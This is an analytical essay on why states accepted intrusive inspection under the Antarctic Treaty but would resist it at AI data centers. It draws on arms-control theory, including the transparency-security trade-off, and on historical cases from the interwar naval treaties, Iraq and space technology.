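# Why intrusive inspection was cheap in empty domains and costly at AI laboratories and data centers

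## What is intrusive inspection, and what can it cost?

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a place to check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States use these inspections to check limits on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material, and their treaties differ widely in how much access they give inspectors. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, gives about as much access as a treaty can. The twelve founding states, and any later party that does substantial research there, may name observers who have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". Polar Journal reported that American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica, without advance notice in January 2026. The treaty's parties welcomed the inspection report when they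 met in May, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

If a Chinese official asked for the same thing at an American data center where a company trains its most advanced AI models, no treaty would require anyone to let the official in. The company would worry about its product, which a thief can copy as a computer file, and the government would worry about any military or intelligence work on the same machines. An American official who asked to inspect a Chinese data center would presumably have no more success.

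A common explanation for the difference is that states accept inspection where there is little to expose. In 1959 Antarctica contained little besides ice, some huts and some scientists, so states gave up little by letting inspectors in. The explanation is plausible, but it would be weaker if states had refused inspectors in other places just as empty, or had let them into factories full of secrets. To test it, we first need to distinguish the several things "intrusive" can mean.

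### Kinds of access

*Anytime access* is a right to inspect without a fixed schedule or the host's consent to the particular visit. Antarctica is the standard example, although even there inspectors usually give some warning. William Muntean, who led an American inspection of three stations in 2020, describes it in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. As a customary courtesy, his team notified the stations about 36 hours before reaching the first one. All three, including one that China was still building, let the team into every part. Elsewhere, "anytime, anywhere" access is mostly an ideal. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes it as rarely achieved or even desirable, since treaties usually restrict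 inspectors' equipment, measurements, area of access and length of stay.

Under *managed access*, the host may limit what inspectors see, provided it offers other evidence of compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a host to remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers before inspectors come in. These measures could hide a violation as well as a trade secret, so the host must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered up is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

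*National technical means* are a state's own methods, such as satellites, for monitoring another state without entering its sites. UNIDIR notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence agencies collect. The better these methods work, the less a state needs to ask for entry. They work well for large fixed objects in the open but badly for small activities inside a big complex of buildings.

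### What makes one inspection more intrusive than another

A treaty can give inspectors wide freedom in one aspect of a visit and little in another. The most obvious aspect is which places they may enter. Observers under the Antarctic Treaty may go anywhere on the continent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an allegation of cheating can lead to a *challenge inspection*, in which inspectors go to one site that the accusing state has named and negotiate how far they may go into each part of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text on AI, suggests that the more sensitive facilities it covers might give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks.

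The amount of notice also matters. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, while short-notice inspections leave it little time to prepare but do not imply suspicion. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it can have five days even at the minimum notice. That is too little time to hide a half-built polar station, but an operator can stop a computing job in seconds and delete its files soon after.

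Inspections also vary in how long inspectors stay. When Australia inspected six Antarctic sites in early 2020, it spent a single day at five of them and just over a week at Russia's Molodezhnaya station, according to the dates in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. The American–Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, by contrast, stationed people and equipment permanently at missile production plants. The proposed *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also calls for continuous on-site verification, and notes that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on the premises. Meat inspection is comparable only in the length of the stay, since a meat inspector works for the producer's own government.

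An inspector who may only look around learns less than one who may also take samples, photograph equipment, copy records or question staff. Small restrictions on these activities can greatly affect how much the inspector learns. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so inspectors learn whether the plant has handled a nerve agent but nothing about what else it makes.

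Who the inspectors are may matter as much as what they do. Antarctic observers are citizens of the state that sends them, while the chemical treaty bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its then head, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued in UNIDIR's *On-site Inspections* (1999) that inspectors loyal to an impartial organization can create more confidence than states could get by inspecting each other. The host also benefits because what these inspectors see does not go straight to a rival's defense ministry. The inspectors still have nationalities, however, and some treaties let the host reject individual inspectors or whole nationalities.

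### What the host pays

The most obvious burdens are expense and disruption. A host normally provides escorts, transport and lodging, and its staff spend the day answering questions. For most facilities this is a nuisance that a government can budget for, but the burden can be much larger. Under the proposed AI agreement, if its technical body judged that the available methods could not rule out prohibited use of a set of chips, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off, which would hurt a company that depends on its computers much more than losing a day of staff time.

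Governments most readily object that intrusive inspection can expose military secrets. As UNIDIR points out, inspectors who visit a base to examine one weapon system may see others on the way. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that each visit would have provided both assurance and an opportunity to spy. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the only category that required inspectors. Other disagreements also stood in the way, so fear of spying does not fully explain the omission.

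Exposing commercial secrets is a different problem, because the firm bears the loss while the state gets most of the security. Inspectors at a chemical factory will normally find only peaceful activity, so nearly everything they learn is irrelevant to the treaty, but some of it may be worth a lot to a competitor. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this episode as a warning for AI and concludes that inspectors should visit only the largest computing clusters, under rules that protect trade secrets.

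Finally, intrusive inspection can lead to false accusations. A state can request a challenge inspection to embarrass a rival, or as cover for collecting information unrelated to the treaty. Honest inspectors can also misread what they find, and automatic monitors raise false alarms. The risk is greater when the host has innocent secrets to protect, because other states may read a refusal to reveal them as an admission of guilt. Managed access requires the host to offer alternative evidence, largely so that it can answer suspicions without exposing those secrets. UNIDIR found in 2003 that challenge inspections had been rare and that the parties had not abused them.

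### What the inspectors pay

The inspecting side bears separate burdens, which are heavy in Antarctica. The American team of 2020 travelled aboard the Coast Guard icebreaker Polar Star, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. Muntean calls travel to the region remarkably expensive and the weather the biggest obstacle to movement there. He reports for CSIS that by early 2024 the treaty's parties had carried out 60 inspections in more than six decades, about one a year for the entire continent. The IAEA, whose inspectors have much narrower rights, carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997 alone, according to its former official Rich Hooper in UNIDIR's 1999 collection.

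Antarctic sites are hard to reach, but inspecting them reveals few of the host's military or commercial secrets. It may still reveal some, since Muntean wants inspectors to look harder at telescopes and satellite ground equipment, which can have military uses. Data centers are roughly the opposite. An inspector could probably drive to one from the nearest airport, but going inside could expose many of the host's secrets.

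### What an AI data center holds

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops AI models near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Its AI laboratory consists of its researchers and the mostly ordinary offices where they write code and plan experiments. The heavy computing happens elsewhere, in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network cables they need. The company may own the building or rent computing from a cloud provider. If it rents, an inspector would need the cooperation of two companies as well as a government.

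The relevant computers contain AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A single chip is far too slow for frontier work, so operators link thousands of them into a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Rules at that scale could apply to frontier development and mass deployment without affecting smaller users.

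An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called *model weights*. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves these weights. In a basic training run, the chips feed the model a batch of examples, compare its output with the right answers, calculate how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat with the next batch. Later stages often reward the model for success at tasks, which changes the weights further. Someone who copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place.

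A *workload* is the computing job that a set of chips is running. It may be training an AI model, running a finished model for users, or something unrelated to AI. The same chips can switch between workloads, and their racks look much the same whichever one is running.

Physical entry reveals less at a data center than at an Antarctic station, where an observer can walk through and check for weapons and fortifications by sight. For data centers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitored entrances and cameras trained on the chips, which would show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Monitors can also measure power draw and heat from the perimeter, which give some clues about how hard the chips are working. But a monitor watching a rack on camera cannot tell whether the chips are carrying out a forbidden training run or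 answering customers' requests. Daley expects that a monitor checking whether a declared run stayed below an agreed size might ask for the chip inventory, the network traffic, information about the workload itself, and details of how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used.

In a chemical plant, most secrets are near the thing inspectors came to check but separate from it. Data centers also have such *colocated secrets*, sensitive information unrelated to the agreement that sits in the same place, since one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. The harder problem at data centers is that the secrets and the object of the inspection are largely the same thing, so shrouding the secrets would also hide what the inspectors need to see. Baker and colleagues name models, data and code as the information that most needs protection from theft,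 and they describe much of the verification task as finding out which models, data and code the operator used.

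## How does the risk of exposing secrets decide whether states accept inspection?

Two rivals that each build a hundred new missiles may end up no safer than before. They could save the money by agreeing not to build them, but each would worry that the other might cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this worry cannot fully explain why such agreements are scarce, because a state that is complying could prove it by letting inspectors in. The paper argues that states often refuse to do so because of a *transparency–security trade-off*: the access that proves compliance may also show the other side things it could use in a war or an arms race. This is a more exact form of the common explanation for Antarctic inspection, in which what a state has to hide matters only in relation to how much the inspectors need to see.

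### The model

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might arm (B) and one that monitors it (A). They bargain over some disputed issue, such as a border, in a series of rounds that can go on forever. Each round runs as follows:

- The monitor either acts against the other state or offers a settlement. The action could be an invasion, but also sanctions or a matching arms program, and it is always costly.
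- If the monitor makes an offer, the other state opens or closes itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
- If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms, at a cost $k$. The investment succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and both sides then know about the new arms at once. If it fails, the state can try again.
- The monitor may detect an investment that has not yet succeeded. The probability is $\tau_c$ if the other state is closed and $\tau_o$ if it is open, and $\tau_o$ is at least as high as $\tau_c$.

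A closed state is still partly visible to satellites and spies, so $\tau_c$ is usually above zero.

Openness also changes how each side would fare in a conflict. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles, notice that a unit is badly equipped, or recruit informants. The monitor can therefore expect at least as much from a conflict with an open opponent ($W_o^A$) as from a conflict with a closed one ($W_c^A$). The state that opens up can expect no more from a conflict than if it had stayed closed, and possibly less.

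Without a deal, the second state stays closed and arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the state stays closed because inspectors would learn things that would hurt it in a conflict, not to conceal its arming, which both sides expect. The appendix also covers the case where both states can arm and monitor each other, with similar results.

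In a deal, the second state refrains from arming and the monitor offers it better terms in return. The deal has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that cheating must be likely enough to come to light:

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n^B-V_p^B)-k$$

$S$ is what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The square bracket is the probability that the cheater loses this reward, either because the new arms appear or because the monitor detects the attempt. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating minus its cost, where $W_n^B$ is the value of being newly armed and $V_p^B$ is the value of being caught and punished. The discount factor $\delta$ is below 1 because both sides care less about later rounds. Solving for $\tau$ gives a minimum level of detection, $\tau_{min}$,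 which is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power.

The *security requirement* is that the monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal:

$$1+\delta W_o^A(\tau_o)-k+\delta[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

This condition adds up what each side could get by breaking the deal openly. The monitor could exploit what it has learned, and the value of doing so, $W_o^A(\tau_o)$, grows with openness. The other state could expel the inspectors and then arm, and it would be left with $V_c^B$ if the arming failed. The 1 is the value of the current round, and the right side is the value of all rounds together. If the two sides could get more in total by breaking the deal than there is to share, no settlement can satisfy both. $\tau_{max}$ is the highest level of openness that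 meets the condition.

Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspection is possible if and only if $\tau_c \ge \tau_{min}$, meaning that the monitor can see enough from outside (Corollary 1). When it cannot, a deal with inspection is possible if and only if $\tau_{min} \le \tau_{max}$, meaning that some level of openness is high enough for the monitor and low enough for the host (Corollary 3).

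Corollary 2 states that if openness does not affect either side's prospects in a conflict, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose that a state could build a decisive weapon in a few weeks and that its rival would need years to respond. If inspectors would notice the first day's work, the rival could start its response on the same day as it would have without an agreement. The rival is no worse off for having signed, and both sides save money for as long as nobody cheats. Detection does not have to be perfect, since both sides gain from the deal and so have something to lose if it collapses.

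For Antarctica, this means that a lack of secrets would be enough to make inspection acceptable even if the continent were a tempting place for a military base. A state may also admit inspectors to a site full of secrets if they need to see only a little of it.

The word "always" in Corollary 2 depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that the probability of detection would reach 1 if inspectors had enough access, such as entry to any place at any time without notice. This is plausible for missile factories, but less so for an activity that looks the same as a permitted one even from close up. A deal limiting such an activity could fail the transparency requirement even if inspectors had complete access.

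### An example with numbers

These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Suppose the chance of detecting cheating is 0.1 without inspection and must reach 0.6 to deter it. The monitor's military gain from inspection equals a slope times the rise in that chance, and the monitor will exploit what it has learned if the gain exceeds 0.9. The host can safely allow a detection chance of up to 0.1 + 0.9/slope.

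| Slope | Monitor's gain at the required detection of 0.6 | Highest safe detection | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | A deal at any level from 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | No deal |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | A deal only between 0.6 and 0.7 |

The third row describes the same site as the second, but the inspectors use a filter that halves how much they learn about other matters for each unit of detection. Any slope up to 1.8 would leave room for a deal, so the filter does not have to make inspection harmless.

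Two other changes could make the deal in the second row possible. Better satellites could raise detection without inspection from 0.1 to 0.3. Inspectors would then need to add only 0.3, for a gain of exactly 0.9, just enough for a deal. Or the parties could choose a limit that needs less checking. Coe and Vaynman note that holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter less.

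In the full model, the payoffs determine the thresholds, and the gain need not rise linearly. But the example shows why a state can want an agreement, intend to comply with it, and still refuse the inspections it requires.

### What makes the trade-off severe

How much an inspection exposes depends largely on what other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, and a state can keep them apart from its armed forces. Building a bomb from finished material is a small job that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives. To check the second ban, inspectors would have to visit more sites, and more sensitive ones.

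Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They argue that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so closing what critics saw as a loophole might have made an agreement impossible.

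How much an inspection exposes also depends on the political system. Where a free press reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the relevant factories, a visit reveals little that a rival could not find out anyway. In a closed state with military-run factories, the same visit could reveal the state of the economy, corruption, or discontent among officers. Impartial inspectors reduce this risk only while both sides trust that there are no spies among them.

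### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each side could see from outside.

A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, wrote in a 1932 internal paper that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns. In the model's terms, $\tau_c$ was already high enough without inspections, so the treaties included none.

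Armies and air forces were harder to count. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France therefore insisted on inspections, mainly to keep watch on Germany, and Britain resisted them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would find out how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which was the secret Britain most wanted to protect. The discovery would have alarmed France in particular, because Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend it against a German attack. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn of their defenses in the Philippines.

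The British evidence is fairly strong because it comes from cabinet papers, in which officials had no foreign audience to impress. Coe and Vaynman also looked for signs of a rival explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found that negotiators argued about the distinction, but each state described the weapons it relied on as defensive, and little in the records connects these arguments to the outcome.

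Their claim that inspections of armies and air forces would have worked is less secure. They point to Germany, where the victors of the First World War imposed intrusive inspections that both Britain and France considered effective. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes failures in the same inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, the inspectors had trouble telling military machines from civilian ones, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under cover of railway work. If even a defeated country could hide artillery from inspectors it could not refuse, then unlimited access might not have solved the detection problem facing the negotiators of the 1930s.

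### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Iraq obstructed many of their visits. American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, although it meant to resume them once sanctions ended.

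Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out to protect himself, even though he had no weapons to hide and risked an invasion. The United States was supporting coup plots against him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to contain a weapons program, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programs, also supplied his bodyguards. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime.

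The pattern of obstruction is good evidence for the theory, because a government that was only hiding weapons would have had no particular reason to focus its obstruction on the places that protected its leader. It also shows that an inspecting state may exploit its access during the inspections rather than in a later war.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the United States acted against Iraq largely to end its weapons programs. If some officials wanted to remove Saddam in any case, proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied them.

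### Two features of a technology

The cases so far suggest that the technology itself affects how hard inspection will be. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tested this idea on every technology that states have used as a weapon or a vehicle for weapons since the industrial revolution. They count 24, from machine guns to satellites. Some of these changed over time, so they score 29 episodes in total, each on two dimensions.

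*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The score depends on whether military versions look different, whether factories make them differently, whether armed forces deploy them recognizably, and how long a civilian version takes to convert. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The score depends on the range of uses and on the cost per unit, since cheap technologies spread further. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must see more, which corresponds to a higher $\tau_{min}$ in the earlier model. When integration is high, they will learn more about other things while they look, which corresponds to a steeper slope.

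| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspection is risky, but states need little of it. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need much inspection but can tolerate it. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need much inspection and cannot tolerate it. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

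In eight cases in the top right zone, which includes the interwar warships, states agreed on limits without any inspection and relied on their own intelligence services. Where they needed inspectors, for example to count tanks in Europe after the Cold War, they restricted when and where the inspectors could go. Nuclear technology is the outstanding success in the bottom left zone. Inspectors need close access because a reactor for electricity and a reactor for bombs look much alike, but seeing every reactor in a country reveals little about its army.

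The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a working verification system. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this zone too.

Their best example is space technology, because it moved from one zone to another. Early satellites did a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. By the 1970s, armies, navies and businesses all depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspection could reveal enough about American space systems to create an unacceptable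 risk. Bad relations cannot fully explain the failure, because the last round of talks failed in the same years that the two governments agreed to inspect each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty.

The data as a whole are less conclusive than this case. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone and only two in the most favorable one. States also failed to reach an agreement on three of the six niche technologies that are hard to distinguish, although Vaynman and Volpe think states had other reasons to avoid limits on two of the three, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles. To avoid inflating their result, Vaynman and Volpe left out components and production equipment, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, most of which would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used. No state had seriously tried to limit these technologies, so counting them as failed arms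 control would have been misleading.

### Other reasons why agreements fail

Some states may simply not want limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that the United States wants to preserve the status quo while its rivals want to overturn it, and that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) is less pessimistic, but it distinguishes three purposes of negotiation (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once. A government that seeks advantage might reject a fair agreement even if verification were perfect.

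Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that believes in superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible. If both sides know who would win the arms race, they can agree on the terms it would have produced and avoid the expense. This reply is sound within their model, where both sides know every cost and probability except whether the other is currently arming. It is weaker if each side expects to win, because the shares they consider fair may then add up to more than there is to divide. If so, they will race even if inspection would expose nothing.

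Domestic politics may also explain why states reject arms agreements. American senators, for example, have fought over whether the government could catch Soviet cheating. Coe and Vaynman treat such fights as a result of the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets, since without it the government could accept whatever level of inspection the most suspicious senator demanded. This probably explains some of the opposition, but a senator who objects to an agreement for electoral reasons might keep demanding more inspection.

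In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in one country makes them more likely. A state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If the rival's politics become unstable, the state is less sure and may risk an agreement, provided that it includes intensive inspection. States that used to rely on informal understandings respond to the same uncertainty by signing lightly monitored agreements. If she is right, a state's willingness to admit inspectors can change within a few years even if the secrets at a site stay the same. The trade-off would then limit which agreements are possible, and politics would strongly influence when states sign them.

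These objections also bear on how much arming the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in the settings they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all spending on those races, not just the share that better inspection would have prevented. The trade-off clearly blocked some agreements in each setting, but nobody has shown what would have happened to the rest of the spending without the trade-off.

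### Can anyone measure the trade-off?

Researchers can't directly measure how much an inspection would weaken a state in a future war, so they rely on what officials said and wrote. This makes it easy to reason in a circle by inferring from states' refusal of inspection that the trade-off must have been severe. Public statements are particularly unreliable. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

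Internal documents are better evidence of how states judge this risk. In 1951, the CIA compared what each superpower would learn from inspecting the other. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, where Soviet spies knew little, and the United States to gain more general knowledge because Soviet society was so closed. But such assessments are opinions, and they can change while the secrets stay the same. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection, partly to hide their own incompetence.

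Vaynman and Volpe reduce the circularity by scoring features of the technology separately and recording states' complaints about espionage with the outcomes. The scores still involve judgment, as a disagreement over missile limits shows. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of missile numbers, but in 1972 they agreed on fairly similar limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which could count missile silos. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. A footnote to Coe and Vaynman's appendix adds a third explanation, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. All three factors probably contributed, but the historical evidence is not enough to separate their effects cleanly.

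### Commercial secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure hurts a state only by weakening it in a war or an arms race. A stolen manufacturing process counts only if it eventually makes the rival stronger. Vaynman and Volpe also include commercial damage, assuming that governments care most about their armed forces and almost as much about their economic power. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspections for industrial espionage, but did not mention any danger to the country's other military secrets.

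Adding commercial losses would change the model's most optimistic result. A military secret hurts the host only if conflict follows, while a trade secret may lose its value as soon as a competitor has it, even if both states keep the agreement forever. This loss acts as a running cost of the deal and reduces the surplus $S$ that sustains it. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that a high enough cost of monitoring could prevent a deal even without a trade-off. They are thinking of inspectors' budgets and consider the problem rare, which is reasonable for salaries and travel but less so for exposing a company's main product.

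When inspection exposes secrets, the monitoring side's firms gain some of what the host's firms lose, so the monitoring side could in principle compensate the host with better terms. But the compensation would go to the host's government, not the firms that bear the loss.

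## Why did states accept inspection at any time in Antarctica?

Commercial secrets mattered little in Antarctica because hardly anyone did business on the continent in 1959. Soviet ships hunted whales in the surrounding seas, and Soviet geologists looked for minerals. But in the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), a secret forecast for senior officials, American intelligence agencies did not expect economic interests to influence Moscow much. Military secrets are a better test of the common explanation, because the two superpowers ran the largest Antarctic programs and the US Navy supported the American one.

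The evidence suggests that states accepted inspection in Antarctica because each had little of its own there to expose to the others, although American ships did carry some secrets. It also helped that no state had to give up a territorial claim. Antarctica was empty, but states still had something to fear there. American officials wanted inspectors because they feared future Soviet bases.

### What Article VII allows

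Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty grants the right to inspect. A state must send its observers' names to the other states with this right, but those states cannot reject them. A country that joins without doing substantial research in Antarctica cannot inspect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Poland were still in this position in the mid-1960s, according to *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966), a note in an American law journal.

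The second paragraph gives observers the right of access at any time. An observer's government does not have to accuse anyone of a violation or explain why it chose a station, and it can inspect as often as it can afford the trip.

The third paragraph opens all stations, installations and equipment to these observers. It also covers ships and aircraft, but only where they load or unload people or cargo in Antarctica. Observers have no right to inspect a warship sailing past or a submarine on patrol off the coast. The most generous inspection clause in arms control therefore excludes the military equipment that was most likely to be in the area.

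The fourth paragraph allows the same states to observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time. The last paragraph requires every party to announce its expeditions, its occupied stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send. Observers can compare what they find with a government's declarations, and an undeclared station would look suspicious whatever it contained.

Governments have to declare soldiers and sailors because the treaty does not ban them. Article I forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but it lets armed forces support research and other peaceful work. An observer who meets naval officers at a station therefore has to work out what they are doing there. This distinguishability problem is fairly mild, because a fort or missile site is large and a state would have to bring in all the material by ship or aircraft, across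 a continent with few other people. An observer could recognize most violations by walking around.

The negotiators made inspection easier by banning all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. One draft of the treaty would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, reported to the Secretary of State in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviet delegation preferred a complete ban and argued that the exception would complicate inspection. The Soviet argument was sound, because a nuclear device for digging a harbor can closely resemble a bomb, and an inspector would have had to examine its design to tell them apart. Under the complete ban, an observer only has to establish that nobody has set off a nuclear explosion.

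Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty does not mention reading documents, questioning staff or taking samples, and it sets out no procedure for deciding whether an observer has asked for too much. The parties had to settle these matters through practice.

### How the United States came to demand inspection

The Soviet Union established a large presence in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958 and involved scientists from about 67 nations. By February 1958 it had five bases there and was building a sixth. The CIA expected it to stay after the program ended and to ignore any international arrangement that left it out.

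The State Department wanted to bring the Soviet Union into an international regime for Antarctica. Its adviser on Antarctica, Ambassador Paul Daniels, had to persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. On January 10 he asked them whether the Soviet Union would be easier to control inside such a regime or outside it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of the Navy, was more worried about ownership. He feared that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot", because the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in territory that New Zealand claimed.

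Burke returned to the subject two weeks later, complaining that the United States kept its international agreements and the Soviet Union did not, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Daniels replied that an international regime would at least give the Americans a better chance to see what the Soviets were doing. Burke pointed out that an airfield could easily be converted to military use, and an army general suggested that the treaty should rule out "purely military" purposes instead of calling for demilitarization.

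President Eisenhower heard the dispute on March 6 (National Security Council, 1958). The Chiefs wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration and to claim territory for the United States as soon as possible. Burke added that Moscow might exploit the plan for propaganda, perhaps by proposing similar administrations for other parts of the world. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that he had shared the Chiefs' position but gave it up because he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force. He now wanted to demilitarize the whole area. He agreed that nobody was likely to use it for military purposes soon, but he was thinking of the next twenty years or more. Few people had seen much value in Alaska when the United States bought it, he said, and Antarctica might also prove useful.

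Eisenhower expected "a very tough inspection problem" once the parties had agreed. Donald Quarles, the acting defense secretary, warned against any agreement with the Soviets that the United States could not enforce, and predicted that the Americans would pay most of the expense. Eisenhower approved the State Department's policy with small changes.

By the time the treaty conference opened in Washington in October 1959, inspection had become a condition of American participation. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the delegation's instructions, required "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica". The wording shows that the Americans wanted to do the inspecting themselves, and they would obviously have to open their own stations in return. The same paper made freezing territorial claims essential. The delegation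 was also to give strong support to excluding the high seas from the treaty area, but did not necessarily have to insist on it.

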